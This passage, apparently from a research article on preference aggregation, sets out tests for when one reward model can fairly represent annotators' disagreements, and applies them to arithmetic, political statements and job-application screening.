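|---|---|---|
| People disagree because some of them make mistakes | Give annotators more time and information, then ask again | They disagree as much as before |
| Nearly everyone is happy with the same response | Measure the cost of sharing | The cost is large |
| The response affects only the user | Ask other people it affects to rate it | Their ratings would change the choice |
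| The result doesn't depend on the sample | Refit the reward model with other mixes of annotators and responses | A different response ranks first |

Researchers should repeat the tests after a chatbot has been in use for a while, because Chang and colleagues showed with a simulated economy that a good fit before a change does not guarantee a good fit afterwards.

If these conditions are correct, a reward model for arithmetic should pass all four tests. One for political statements should fail at least the test of more time and information, because much of the disagreement about such statements is about values. A reward model for screening job applications might seem to pass if researchers ask only recruiters, who may largely agree with each other, but fail if they also ask the applicants.
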